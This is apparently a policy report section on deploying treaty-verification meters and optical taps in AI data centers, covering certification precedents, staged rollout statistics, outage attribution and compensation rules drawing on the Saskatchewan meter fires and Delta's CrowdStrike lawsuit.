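The Chemical Weapons Convention has governed foreign equipment at industrial sites since 1997. The treaty's inspection rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, define approved equipment as devices certified by the treaty organization's Technical Secretariat. Member states approve the list of equipment. When inspectors arrive, the host state can check each item against its approved description and exclude anything that doesn't match, but it can't exclude approved equipment at will.

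The treaty organization's 2016 update to the list gives the manufacturer and model of even the inspectors' tape measures (OPCW, 2016). An AI agreement should be equally specific, because a host that knows the exact model of a meter may be able to buy one and take it apart without touching the units that inspectors rely on.

The treaty also requires inspectors to obey the site's safety rules and avoid unnecessary delays. They may not operate the plant themselves, so if they want a valve opened, they ask the plant's staff to do it. This supports having the host's electricians connect the meter at a data center.

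Some of the Convention's rules would work badly for permanent equipment. Chemical inspectors mostly use portable instruments that they take home, and the treaty makes the approved equipment they carry inviolable. If the same protection applied to a meter in a live panel, an electrical inspector might not be allowed to open it after a fire. An AI agreement should state that international approval doesn't replace local safety approval, and that safety officials can always have the meter disconnected. A national agency could handle disagreements. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already leads and escorts chemical inspections at declared facilities under its *15 C.F.R. Part 716* (2006).

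The IAEA is a closer match, because it leaves cameras and other instruments in nuclear plants for years. It tests and authorizes each type of device before inspectors use it routinely. Its digital cameras still failed near radiation, because approval covers only the hazards that testers anticipate.

### The Saskatchewan meter fires

In the summer of 2014, eight new electricity meters burned or melted on the outside walls of buildings in Saskatchewan, Canada. The provincial utility, SaskPower, had installed about 108,000 of the meters, all made by Sensus. SaskPower stopped installing them in July, and the government ordered it to remove them all.

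According to Crown Investments Corporation of Saskatchewan's *Smart Meter Review* (2014), the inquiry's engineers concluded that moisture and dirt inside the meters were a major factor in the fires. The cases had gaps where water could get in and no drain to let it out, and heavy rain had preceded several of the fires. The engineers found no sign that poor installation was to blame. Fully qualified tradespeople had installed five of the eight meters. Sensus blamed high voltage from the utility, but the engineers found no evidence for this.

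The conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the engineers had inspected only two of the burned meters and had not yet seen the results of two outside laboratory studies.

The meters met four American standards for electricity meters, including one for accuracy, but the inquiry found no evidence that they met any UL safety standard. UL published the first edition of UL 2735, a safety standard written specifically for utility meters, in May 2013. SaskPower had already chosen its supplier by then, but had not yet bought the more than 100,000 meters it purchased in three weeks that autumn. The rival models the engineers looked at didn't meet UL 2735 either, so SaskPower could not easily have used the standard to choose a better meter. UL's *Electric Utility Meters* (2025) describes the current edition, which applies in the United States and Canada.

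SaskPower also had warnings. A rejected bidder had raised concerns about Sensus, a former Sensus employee had alleged similar fires in an Alabama lawsuit, and a Philadelphia utility had replaced thousands of Sensus meters after some overheated. One lesson from a SaskPower staff visit to Philadelphia was to have UL test the meters independently, but SaskPower relied on assurances from Sensus instead. Global News reported that SaskPower's chief executive resigned after the inquiry.

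SaskPower's lawyers had advised it to buy and install the meters in small batches. This would have limited the damage, but a small batch would probably have had no fires to reveal the fault. About one meter in 13,500 burned, so the chance of even one fire among the 400 meters in the utility's pilot project was about 3%.

Opening the meters would have been much more informative. Customers' meters were already coming back with faults, and in at least three that SaskPower had recorded as having display problems, the engineers found burn marks in the same place as in the meters that caught fire. Yet while SaskPower was removing the rest, it threw away working meters without examining them. The engineers recommended taking apart a statistical sample.

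A treaty meter in a dry electrical room is less exposed to moisture, although a leak from a liquid-cooled rack could have the same effect. There would also be far fewer meters. Across all models, SaskPower recorded about 64 burned, melted or exploded meters a year among roughly 490,000 customers. At that rate, 500 treaty meters would have one such failure about every 15 years.

### Joint laboratories, teardowns and host-built meters

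A laboratory that both sides choose could test one design for everyone. It might be in a neutral country, and engineers from both sides could be present when it opens the sample. Its report could have a safety section for the host and the local inspector, and a confidential section on the sealed module.

The main obstacle to choosing a laboratory is legal recognition. For an American site, OSHA would have to recognize the laboratory for the relevant standard, and it may not recognize a respected European one. Politics can also limit the choice of laboratory. In 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission decided to stop recognizing interference-testing laboratories that China's government and certain other governments own or control. The parties should check that a laboratory is recognized before they agree to use it.

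Random teardowns would test whether the delivered meters match the approved sample. Suppose the inspecting party delivers a batch of 500 meters, and the host picks some at random to take apart. If the examiners always recognize the flaw when they see it, the chance of finding it is:

| Meters with the flaw | Chance of finding it in 10 teardowns | Chance of finding it in 50 teardowns |
|---|---|---|
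| All 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 25 (5%) | 40% | 93% |
| 5 (1%) | 10% | 41% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |

Ten teardowns are enough to catch a bad design like the one in Saskatchewan, where every case had the same gaps, but they are a weak check for a fault in only a few units. Reassembly could void the opened meters' approval, so those meters should stay out of service and the inspecting party would need to supply extras. For the sealed module, the two sides would have to agree on who may look inside and what they may keep.

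Host-built equipment avoids most of the certification problem. The parties agree on an open design, a manufacturer in the host's country builds it, and a local laboratory approves it in the normal way. Spare parts are nearby, factory inspectors don't have to cross a hostile border, and the host's suppliers have less reason to object. However, the inspecting party's job becomes harder, because it has to verify that the host's meters give true readings.

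This seems a good trade for power meters. The hardware is simple, and the inspecting party can check it the same way it checks meters the host already owns, with random teardowns and a reference clamp. The quickest approach is to connect the inspecting party's low-power signing module to the data port of a commercial meter that already has a listing in the host's country. A network gateway is more difficult because no quick outside measurement can show that it records all the traffic correctly. For a gateway, the host could build the case, power supply and fans, and the inspecting party could supply the sealed electronics.

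## Staged installation and finding the cause of a failure

If a host installs all its treaty equipment at once, a single design fault can affect the whole data center, and no unmonitored machines remain for comparison. Installing it in stages limits the harm and makes the cause of a failure easier to establish. The cause is hard to establish afterward because large clusters fail so often that an outage soon after installation may well be a coincidence.

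Nobody has yet installed treaty equipment this way in a large data center, so the evidence here comes from cluster failure records, software release practice, vaccine safety research and a dispute over IAEA cameras. The detection times are calculated rather than measured.

### Recording what is normal

Before anyone fits a tap or a meter, the host needs several weeks of records from the machines that will be monitored. The records should cover training interruptions, breaker trips, temperatures and training speed, plus the flaps, error counts and received light levels on each link.

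Some variation in training speed is normal. Llama 3's varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat slowed the GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. If the baseline was measured the night before, a 1% slowdown at noon would not be evidence that the monitoring equipment caused it.

The records also have to cover the parts that treaty equipment could affect. *From Detection to Recovery* analyzes only failures that produce an error code in the GPU's driver, which leaves out problems such as faulty optical cables. A baseline built from those codes alone would not help settle a dispute about taps.

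Both sides should agree on the categories beforehand, because companies classify failures differently. For example, Meta groups network switches and cables together, while a ByteDance breakdown lists active optical cables separately. The host can then send the inspecting party a hash of the finished baseline, so that nobody can change it later without being detected.

### From a replica to the whole cluster

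The next step is to test the treaty devices on a replica, a rack or pod that has the same transceivers, breakers and software as the real ones but runs no customers' work. Engineers from both sides can cut the power to each device, crash its software and pull out its fibers. The US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiments, which Panda mentions, are a precedent for such joint trials. In 1988, each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

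The replica needs the host's own network design, because the same fault can have very different effects on different designs. In *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) cut one link to a machine. On a network with a single path, the connection crashed. With four parallel networks and hardware load balancing, it recovered to 75% of full speed within 3 milliseconds, but with software load balancing, recovery took 1.08 seconds.

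A replica can't show everything that happens at full scale. In the same team's simulation of a 256,000-GPU cluster, link flaps made the slowest collective operations take 20% longer if the network adapted within 10 milliseconds, and 260% longer if it took 300 milliseconds.

After the replica, installers add the monitoring equipment to one working pod. Software engineers call this kind of limited first installation canarying. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty update makes 20% of requests fail wherever it is installed. If only 5% of the service has the update, 1% of all requests fail.

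In synchronous training, however, a fault in one pod can stop the entire run, so the first pod to receive the monitoring equipment should serve users or train a small model of its own. It should run at full load, because many performance problems appear only then. Google also advises testing one change at a time, so the host should postpone other updates to that pod.

If the first pod runs smoothly, the equipment probably has no gross defect, but its reliability at scale remains uncertain. When no device fails during a test, the parties can be 95% confident that:

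mean time between failures ≥ device-hours tested ÷ 3

The table applies this to a cluster the size of Llama 3's, with 32 pods and about 33,000 links. The last column assumes that every link has a tap and that every tap failure stops the run.

| Stage | Taps | Duration | Mean time between failures, if none fail | Stops in the full cluster could be as frequent as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | 100 | 2 weeks | At least 11,200 hours | Every 20 minutes |
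| One pod | 1,000 | 2 weeks | At least 112,000 hours | Every 3.4 hours |
| Four pods | 4,000 | 4 weeks | At least 900,000 hours | Every 27 hours |
| Sixteen pods | 16,000 | 4 weeks | At least 3.6 million hours | Every 4.5 days |

One pod could therefore run for two weeks without an interruption even if the taps would double the number of interruptions. The later stages need to be larger and longer than the first, which conflicts with the goal of deploying everything within weeks.

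### Maintenance windows and new buildings

Planned maintenance is a good time to install taps, because the machines are already out of the training run and the work adds little extra downtime. Automated maintenance, such as firmware and Linux updates, interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 about once a day. But if a machine gets new firmware and a new tap in the same hour, nobody can later tell which one caused a fault. The host should give the same firmware to some untapped machines that day, so that a firmware fault would appear in both groups.

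In a new building, technicians can install taps before there is any work to interrupt. But new clusters have more faults. Khashab and colleagues report that construction dust can get into optical connectors and cause flaps. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes language models trained on a Spanish cluster, states that more faulty GPUs and more maintenance were expected because the cluster was new.

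A new building also has no earlier failure record to compare against. If the host records a baseline in the first month and adds taps in the third, the cluster may become more reliable because technicians have replaced the bad cables, which could hide a real problem with the taps. It is better to tap some of the links during construction, leave the rest untapped, and compare the two groups as they age.

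### When to stop

The parties should write down the stop conditions before the first pod goes live, while neither side knows whom the conditions will favor. A fire, an injury or a tripped breaker on a circuit with new equipment should immediately pause installation of that type of equipment everywhere.

For common faults, the stop condition can be a fault count. If the cluster has about five flaps a day, as assumed earlier, one pod would normally have 2.3 in two weeks. The chance of seven or more is less than 1%, so seven would be a reasonable limit.

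Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the parties test the accumulated data at ten evenly spaced times and stop at the first result significant at the 5% level, harmless equipment has about a 19% chance of failing the test. Using a level of about 1% at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%.

Reaching a limit should pause the installation and put the old cables back in place, but it should not count as a finding that the monitoring equipment is at fault. Google similarly notes that the updated and unchanged parts of a software service share networks and other systems, so a problem elsewhere can make the update look faulty. An inspecting party will agree to sensitive limits more readily if reaching one carries no blame.

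### Why an outage after installation proves little

Llama 3's training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about 7.8 times a day. If such stops are independent, the chance of at least one in the hour after a technician fits a tap is 28%, even if the tap causes none. Network and power faults alone stopped training about once every 29 hours, so the chance of at least one such stop in the first day after installation is 57%.

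Vaccination campaigns also have to distinguish the harm they cause from coincidence. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes how Israel interrupted a flu vaccination campaign in 2006 after four people died within 24 hours of their injections. All four had been at high risk of sudden death. Investigators concluded that the deaths were coincidental, and the campaign resumed. The paper recommends calculating the expected number of coincidences beforehand. At the rate for men in Beijing, about one person in a million would suffer sudden cardiac death within a day of vaccination by chance. A host and an inspecting party could similarly publish, before installation, a forecast of the outages that would happen anyway.

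Comparing the failure rate before and after installation takes a surprisingly long time. Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, give several formulas for the number of events needed. One of them, adapted to detect a change in either direction over two equal periods, is:

stops needed in the "before" period = 7.85 × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the new failure rate divided by the old one. The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size) and 5% significance (a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed). For a 5% rise, r is 1.05, and the formula gives about 6,440 stops. At 7.8 stops a day, that takes 830 days.

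| Rise in interruptions | Stops needed before installation | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (50,000 devices that each fail once per 10 million hours) | 70,300 | 25 years |
| 5% | 6,440 | 830 days |
| 12% (the same devices at Alibaba's link failure rate) | 1,160 | 149 days |
| 20% | 433 | 56 days |
| 50% | 80 | 10 days |
| 100% | 25 | 3 days |

A before-and-after comparison would therefore reveal a disaster within days but would never detect the small increase that good equipment might cause.

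Even these times are optimistic, because they assume that nothing else changes. The failure rate on one of Meta's research clusters varied sevenfold within a year. Over 830 days, a host would replace much of its software and some of its hardware. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, a study of vaccine monitoring, tested the method of comparing current rates with past ones on health problems that the vaccines could not have caused. The method wrongly flagged 20–100% of them.

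The same kind of check would work in a data center. An optical tap can't damage a GPU's memory, so if memory faults rise by 20% along with link failures after installation, something else has probably changed, such as the workload or the temperature.

### Tapping a random half of the links

A better method is to fit taps to a randomly chosen half of the links and compare both halves over the same weeks. Heat, software updates and aging then affect both groups equally.

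It also helps to count flaps on each link instead of interruptions to the whole run. Suppose taps make link failures 50% more common. Switches and cables caused only 35 of the 419 interruptions to Llama 3's training, so total interruptions would rise by about 4%. Detecting that rise by comparing interruptions before and after installation would take more than three years of data from each period. Comparing flaps on the tapped and untapped halves would show the full 50% difference.

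How quickly this works depends on how often links flap, and estimates of that rate vary enormously. The table's low figure is the five flaps a day assumed earlier. The high figure comes from Khashab and colleagues, who simulated 10 flaps a minute in a cluster of about 64,000 endpoints, which scales to about 3,600 a day in a cluster a quarter of that size. They describe their rate as a conservative worst case that real clusters reach only a small fraction of the time.

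| Rise in flaps on tapped links | Time to detect at 5 flaps a day | Time to detect at 3,600 flaps a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 years | 3.6 days |
| 20% | 166 days | 6 hours |
| 50% | 31 days | 1 hour |
| 100% | 9 days | 20 minutes |

Even at the low rate, the 50% rise would be visible in a month. A 5% rise would take years to detect, but at that rate it would add only about one flap a week, which hardly matters. The parties can also compare error counts, which change long before a link drops and may give an answer within hours.

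Araujo and colleagues report one transceiver fault that made four links flap in rapid succession, and repairs to one link often disturb its neighbors. The parties should therefore use the lottery to assign whole patch panels to each group, not single links. A few bad panels could still distort the totals. To check, a computer can reshuffle the "tapped" and "untapped" labels among the panels thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference between the groups as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

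Technicians could check whether failures come from the splitter or from dust let in during installation by fitting some untapped links with a dummy, a new cable with the same connectors but no splitter. If the links with dummies flap (repeatedly drop and reconnect) as often as the tapped ones, technicians need to keep the connections cleaner during installation rather than change the tap.

Training speed is a poor measure for this comparison, because one bad link slows both halves of a synchronous run. The inspecting party also has to accept that half of the links go unmonitored during the trial. This may matter little for the internal network, where Cankaya expects the inspectors to sample the traffic anyway.

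Random assignment won't help much with power meters, because a site has far fewer of them and breakers trip too rarely for a useful comparison. Instead, the parties have to work out the cause of each trip.

### Evidence for a single outage

The most useful evidence is often the order of events, since a cause can't come after its effect. If a tap lost power 40 milliseconds after its link went down, the power loss didn't bring down the link. But the recorded order is reliable only if the clocks agree to within much less than 40 milliseconds. In the transceiver fault described above, the network cards and the switches recorded slightly different times for the same flaps. Ordinary network time protocols can leave clocks off by several milliseconds, while the precision versions used in finance keep them accurate to about a microsecond.

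Secrecy measures in Cankaya's design prevent the inspecting party from telling exactly when a tap failed. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data, and the host may forward the tap's messages in batches or at random intervals. The tap should therefore keep a precise log in sealed memory inside the building, which both sides can read together after an incident.

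To find the cause of a power failure, the parties need a recorder that samples voltage and current thousands of times a second. A breaker can clear a fault in 0.05 seconds, so a meter that reports once a second would miss it. A short in a meter's wiring makes current surge toward the meter as the voltage falls, whereas a dip in the utility supply lowers the voltage on every panel at once without that surge.

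Test messages can narrow down the location of a network failure. In the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, each machine sends some messages on a round trip to its nearest switch and others to a switch one level up. If only the longer trips fail, the fault is probably between the two switches. A reflectometer, which sends a pulse of light down the fiber and times the echoes, can then show whether the break is at the splitter.

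If the fault comes and goes, technicians can put the old cable back and wait. A link that had been flapping once a day on average would go a week without a flap by chance only 0.1% of the time. Technicians should then refit the tap to see whether the flaps return, because unplugging the cable may have fixed the problem by removing dirt.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who keeps it | What the other side sees |
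|---|---|---|---|
| Host's event logs | When switches, network cards and servers failed | Host | Times and locations for the affected equipment |
| Treaty device's log | When the device lost power, crashed or restarted | Sealed memory in the building | Entries around the incident, read jointly |
| Power waveforms | Where an electrical fault began | A recorder with both sides' seals | A few seconds around the incident |
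| Link error counts and received light | Gradual dimming or a sudden break | Host | Counts for the affected links |
| Failed parts and their neighbors | Burns, cracks, dirt, bad joints | A locker with two locks, on site | A joint examination |

These records could expose secrets, such as when detailed power waveforms reveal what kind of model the host may be training. As with network traffic, the host can keep the logs, send the inspecting party only their hashes every few minutes, and disclose the logs for the relevant minutes after an outage. The hashes can't show that the logs were accurate or complete to begin with.

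Physical parts are harder to replace as evidence than logs. Technicians in a hurry tend to throw away burned connectors, so the agreement should require them to photograph each one in place and keep it. Cankaya wants optical parts to be hot-swappable so that inspectors can send one to a laboratory at short notice. Hot-swapping would also let the host restore service while the suspect part is kept for a joint teardown.

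### Why either side might get the cause wrong

A host that dislikes the monitoring has a reason to blame it for outages, especially if a fault means the equipment is removed. With almost eight interruptions a day, it would have frequent opportunities to do so. The host may also sincerely suspect the equipment because it is foreign and unfamiliar. The inspecting party has a reason to deny a fault, since admitting one could mean losing its ability to monitor the site and having to replace the same device everywhere else.

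One example is the dispute over the IAEA's cameras at Iran's Karaj centrifuge workshop. Iran removed the four cameras after an apparent sabotage attack in June 2021. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Arms Control Today) reports that Iran wrote to the agency in October that it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. Iran cited this investigation as a reason to keep inspectors out, according to *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it was absurd to think the attackers had used the cameras and that nobody could tamper with them.

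Under a deal the two sides reached in December, Iranian security and judicial officials could analyze a sample camera and its technical information with inspectors present, according to IAEA (2021). This is a useful model for a joint examination, but the deal came almost six months after the attack. A sample can also show only what that type of camera can do, not what happened to the four at Karaj. The missing recording unit from one of them remained unexplained.

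An agreement can weaken both incentives by requiring that a tap of a different make replace any suspect tap within days of its removal. Removing a device then does not end the monitoring, so the host gains little from a false accusation and the inspecting party loses little by admitting a real fault.

### Agreeing on an investigation beforehand

Cankaya calls a closely related difficulty the attribution problem. If a hash doesn't match, the cause could be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. As with gaps in monitoring, a host could use malfunctions as an excuse. But if the inspecting party treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. An outage raises the same problem for the host, which then suspects the inspecting party's equipment.

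Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure. The procedure should end "in attribution to either technical error, or malice." Because the investigation itself is partly political, the paper leaves it out of scope.

The case for settling the procedure early is strong. After an outage, each side will favor the rules that suit it, and evidence disappears while they argue. At Karaj, more than two months passed before inspectors could examine the damaged cameras. An agreement could set deadlines such as these:

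| Time after the outage | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The host restores service and keeps every part it removes |
| 1 hour | Both sides save their logs and exchange hashes of them |
| 1 day | They compare times and locations, and close the case if no treaty equipment was involved |
| 1 week | Technicians swap parts on site and try to reproduce the fault on the replica |
| 30 days | An agreed laboratory takes the parts apart with both sides present |
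| 45 days | A panel reports the cause, or reports that it could not find one |

Most cases should close within a day, because GPUs and their memory cause most stops. The panel could have one engineer from each side and a chair whom both accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a jointly governed technical secretariat for a US-China agreement on AI. Such a body could appoint the chair and store copies of the evidence.

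Some cases will stay unresolved, so there are more possible outcomes than the two Cankaya gives. Even with full access to its own machines, Meta had no clear explanation for 10% of the 678 interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues describe. It listed 7 as unknown and another 61 as communication timeouts, which are more a symptom than a cause. Corrupted calculations were especially hard to trace, and some of those investigations took several days.

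The agreement therefore needs a rule for failures whose cause remains unknown. After a fire, an injury or a tripped breaker, the suspect type of equipment should stay disconnected until it passes new tests, because a mistake could kill someone. After a lost link or a slow training run, the device should be replaced and monitoring should continue, with no finding against either side. Decisions about compensating the host may call for a different standard of proof.

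How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Even when individual failures can't be explained, counting them together can show whether the taps are causing some of them. Suppose over a year the tapped half of the links has 120 unexplained flaps and the untapped half has 80. If flaps are independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The taps probably caused about 40 of the 120, and the panel could order a new design on that basis without knowing which 40. To keep making this comparison after the rollout ends, the parties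 should leave a small random group of links untapped.

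## Who pays for an outage

Under existing law, the host would probably bear most of the cost if treaty equipment stopped its data center by accident. Inspection treaties offer little help with accidents, international organizations are usually immune from lawsuits, and suppliers limit their liability by contract. An AI agreement would therefore need its own rules on compensation.

No court or tribunal has decided a claim over equipment that monitors an AI treaty. The evidence here comes from treaty texts, court rulings, a lawsuit over a faulty security update, and the experience of Russian telecom companies that have to install state equipment. The compensation schemes at the end are only proposals.

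### What six hours cost

Suppose a faulty treaty device stops a training cluster of 100,000 accelerators for six hours. The simplest measure of the loss is the price of renting the same computing time. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for Nvidia's B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour on October 1, 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. At that price:

100,000 accelerators × 6 hours × $8.50 = $5.1 million

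At other prices, the same six hours would cost between $1.6 million and $6.5 million, depending on the chip and the price index. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions. For the newer B300, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $10.85 an hour in late November. Averages across chips are a poor substitute for chip-specific prices. The $5.45 median for recent chips in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, for example, covers both the B200 and the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

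The inspecting party could object that a customer who rents 100,000 accelerators gets a discount, and that a host who owns its machines pays no rent at all. Cankaya values a pod of 256 GPUs at about $10 million. Spread over four years, that is about $1.10 per GPU-hour, or $0.7 million for the six-hour outage. The host also saves on electricity, but only about $65,000 at 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator and $60 per megawatt-hour.

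The host could argue that it lost much more than machine time. If the cluster had been serving users, it would have lost $6.5 million to $9.8 million in sales, based on Cankaya's two estimates of a pod's daily revenue. A training cluster has no sales to lose, but an outage may delay the finished model. If the model would earn $10 billion a year, launching six hours late would lose $6.8 million in revenue, and launching a week late would lose $192 million.

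| What counts as the loss | Claim for a six-hour stop |
|---|---|
| Purchase cost of the machines, spread over four years | $0.7 million |
| Rental value at $8.50 an hour | $5.1 million |
| Rental value, plus an hour to restart and repeat lost work | $6.0 million |
| Lost sales, if the cluster had been serving users | $6.5–9.8 million |
| Launch delayed by six hours | $6.8 million |
| Launch delayed by a week | $192 million |

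The largest claim is almost 300 times the smallest, and the difference doesn't depend on who caused the outage. The delay claims are also the weakest, because customers who wait a week for a model may still buy it, and the host still earns money from its previous model in the meantime. An agreement that fixed a price per accelerator-hour in advance would prevent most of this dispute.

### What nuclear safeguards agreements provide

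The closest treaty precedent is INFCIRC/153, the model for most countries' nuclear safeguards agreements, which appears in IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Several of its paragraphs bear on who pays:

| Paragraph | Rule |
|---|---|
| 4 | The parties must design safeguards to avoid "undue interference" in the operation of facilities |
| 15 | Each side pays its own expenses, but the agency reimburses extraordinary ones that it requested and agreed to beforehand |
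| 16 | The state's legal protection against third-party claims for nuclear damage, including insurance, also covers the agency |
| 17 | International law governs claims between the state and the agency for other damage |
| 22 | If talks fail, either side can take most disputes to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding |

Paragraph 4 would not help much after an accident. It requires the parties to design safeguards that avoid undue interference, not to guarantee that none will occur, so the failure of a carefully designed meter might not break the rule. "Undue" also implies that the plant must tolerate some interference.

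Paragraph 16 mainly protects the agency, though it might look like a promise to pay for damage. If a nuclear accident injures people nearby, the agency and its officials get the same protection from the injured people's claims as the state's own nationals.

That leaves paragraph 17 for a tripped breaker or a broken camera. It covers claims between the state and the agency, so the company that runs the plant can't bring a claim under it and has to persuade its government to do so. The paragraph sets no amount, deadline or standard of proof. No award under it appears to be public, so a host can't look up what earlier claims were worth.

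International law fills some of these gaps, but not in the host's favor. Under articles completed in 2011 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, an international organization is responsible only for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It then owes full reparation, including lost profits that the claimant can establish. The award can be smaller if the injured side's own negligence contributed to the damage. The Commission's 2001 articles set similar rules for states, so it would make little difference if a rival government did the inspecting.

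The main obstacle to compensation is that it requires a breach. An inspecting party that followed every agreed procedure has probably breached nothing and owes nothing, even if a capacitor failed. The 2011 articles are also not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them, and governments and organizations disagree about how far they reflect binding law.

The drafters of an AI agreement could solve this by requiring a specific result, for example that treaty equipment cause the host to lose no more than a set number of accelerator-hours a year. Exceeding the limit would then be a breach, whether or not anyone had been careless.

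### Immunity from lawsuits

A company that sued the inspecting party directly would probably lose before a court considered what caused the outage. The IAEA's 1959 agreement on privileges and immunities protects the agency from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives that protection. INFCIRC/153 requires states outside the 1959 agreement to grant the agency enough immunity to do its work effectively.

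Courts apply such immunity even when the harm is severe. After a cholera outbreak in Haiti that killed about 10,000 people, victims sued the UN in New York, alleging that its peacekeepers had brought the disease. In 2016, a US appeals court held that the UN was immune, although the victims argued that it had failed to offer them any other way to settle their claims.

Some international organizations have less protection from lawsuits. In 2019, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that organizations relying on an American immunity statute get only the immunity a foreign government would get, which generally doesn't cover commercial activity. A treaty can still grant more immunity, and checking compliance with an arms control agreement isn't obviously commercial.

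If the inspecting party is a foreign government, American law allows some suits against it over injuries and property damage in the United States. A burned switchboard might qualify, but a training run that stopped and restarted without hardware damage probably would not.

Without immunity, a host government could use its own courts to harass inspectors or seize their equipment. A narrow exception would keep most of this protection. The inspecting party could agree in advance to arbitrate claims over outages, up to a fixed amount, and remain immune in all other matters.

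### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The manufacturer of a treaty device usually has no immunity of its own, so the host might sue it instead. Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike is the best guide to such a claim, because CrowdStrike's software, like treaty equipment, monitors other companies' machines and can stop them if it fails.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows devices. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta estimated that the outage cost it $550 million but saved it $50 million in fuel, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

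Delta's contract with CrowdStrike caps the total that either company can owe the other and excludes indirect loss, meaning the further consequences of a failure, such as lost business. Both clauses are common, and they can be strict. In a contract that the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quotes in an unrelated software case, neither side could claim lost profits, and other damages could not exceed the fees due under the contract. If a host bought 500 of the $77 power clamps on those terms, it could usually recover at most $38,500, less than 1% of the $5.1 million claim.

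To get past these limits, Delta Air Lines (2024) also made claims that did not depend on the contract, including fraud, a defective product, computer trespass and gross negligence. Gross negligence is roughly a failure to take even slight care, while ordinary negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Many courts will not let a company use a contract to avoid liability for gross negligence. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike barely tested the update, did not release it in stages, and installed it even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates.

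In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's gross negligence and trespass claims against CrowdStrike continue and dismissed its fraud claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. At that stage, a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail, so the ruling does not mean that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

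The judge was skeptical of Delta's attempt to avoid the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from using negligence law to recover purely financial losses that its contract should cover. She wrote that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any award in the "single-digit-millions of dollars," but the court has not decided the amount.

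The case is unresolved, and CrowdStrike said in its report for the quarter that ended in April 2026 that the two companies were still exchanging evidence. By then its outage-related expenses had reached about $196 million after insurance, including the two earlier years reported in CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. That total covers more than Delta's suit, but it suggests that a dispute over who pays can cost more than the award.

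Passengers who sued CrowdStrike did worse than Delta. A federal court dismissed their suit because federal airline law overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike 2025), and an appeals court agreed in May 2026. This reasoning applies only to airlines, so it wouldn't stop an AI company's customers from suing.

If the inspecting party buys the treaty equipment, the host would have no contract with the manufacturer, which could leave it in a weaker position than Delta. In many US states, the economic loss rule could also block a negligence claim if no hardware was damaged. Before installation, the host should get a direct warranty from the manufacturer, with a liability cap based on the value of the cluster rather than the price of the device. The manufacturer would charge more for this, or might refuse.

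The host's own conduct would also matter. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta recovered slowly because its systems were old and it refused help, and they pointed to other airlines that recovered sooner. A host that saved checkpoints too rarely or had no spare machines would face the same argument. A manufacturer that released its firmware in stages and waited for the host's approval would be much harder to accuse of gross negligence or trespass.

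### Russia's filtering boxes

Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law already requires internet providers to install inline equipment in their working networks that inspects and can block traffic, and the government supplies it free of charge, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Human Rights Watch describes the law as part of a long effort to bring the Russian internet under state control. That purpose is very different from arms control, but the law raises a similar question about who pays for an accident.

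Some of these devices have reportedly caused outages. ForkLog's *Media* describes a failure at the regional provider Obit, apparently in 2021. Company sources blamed a conflict between a filtering box and Obit's own equipment, and said staff restored service by taking the box out of the traffic path. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, said the box was working normally again after three hours. It also warned that companies can be fined up to a million rubles for changing the settings of such equipment. A source at a larger operator reported similar failures.

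The digital ministry said "the owner of the infrastructure" was responsible, which could mean either Obit, which owned the network, or Roskomnadzor, which owned the box. The evidence is weak because it comes from unnamed employees with a reason to blame the state. But it shows how a vague rule can leave a company with an outage that it could be fined for ending.

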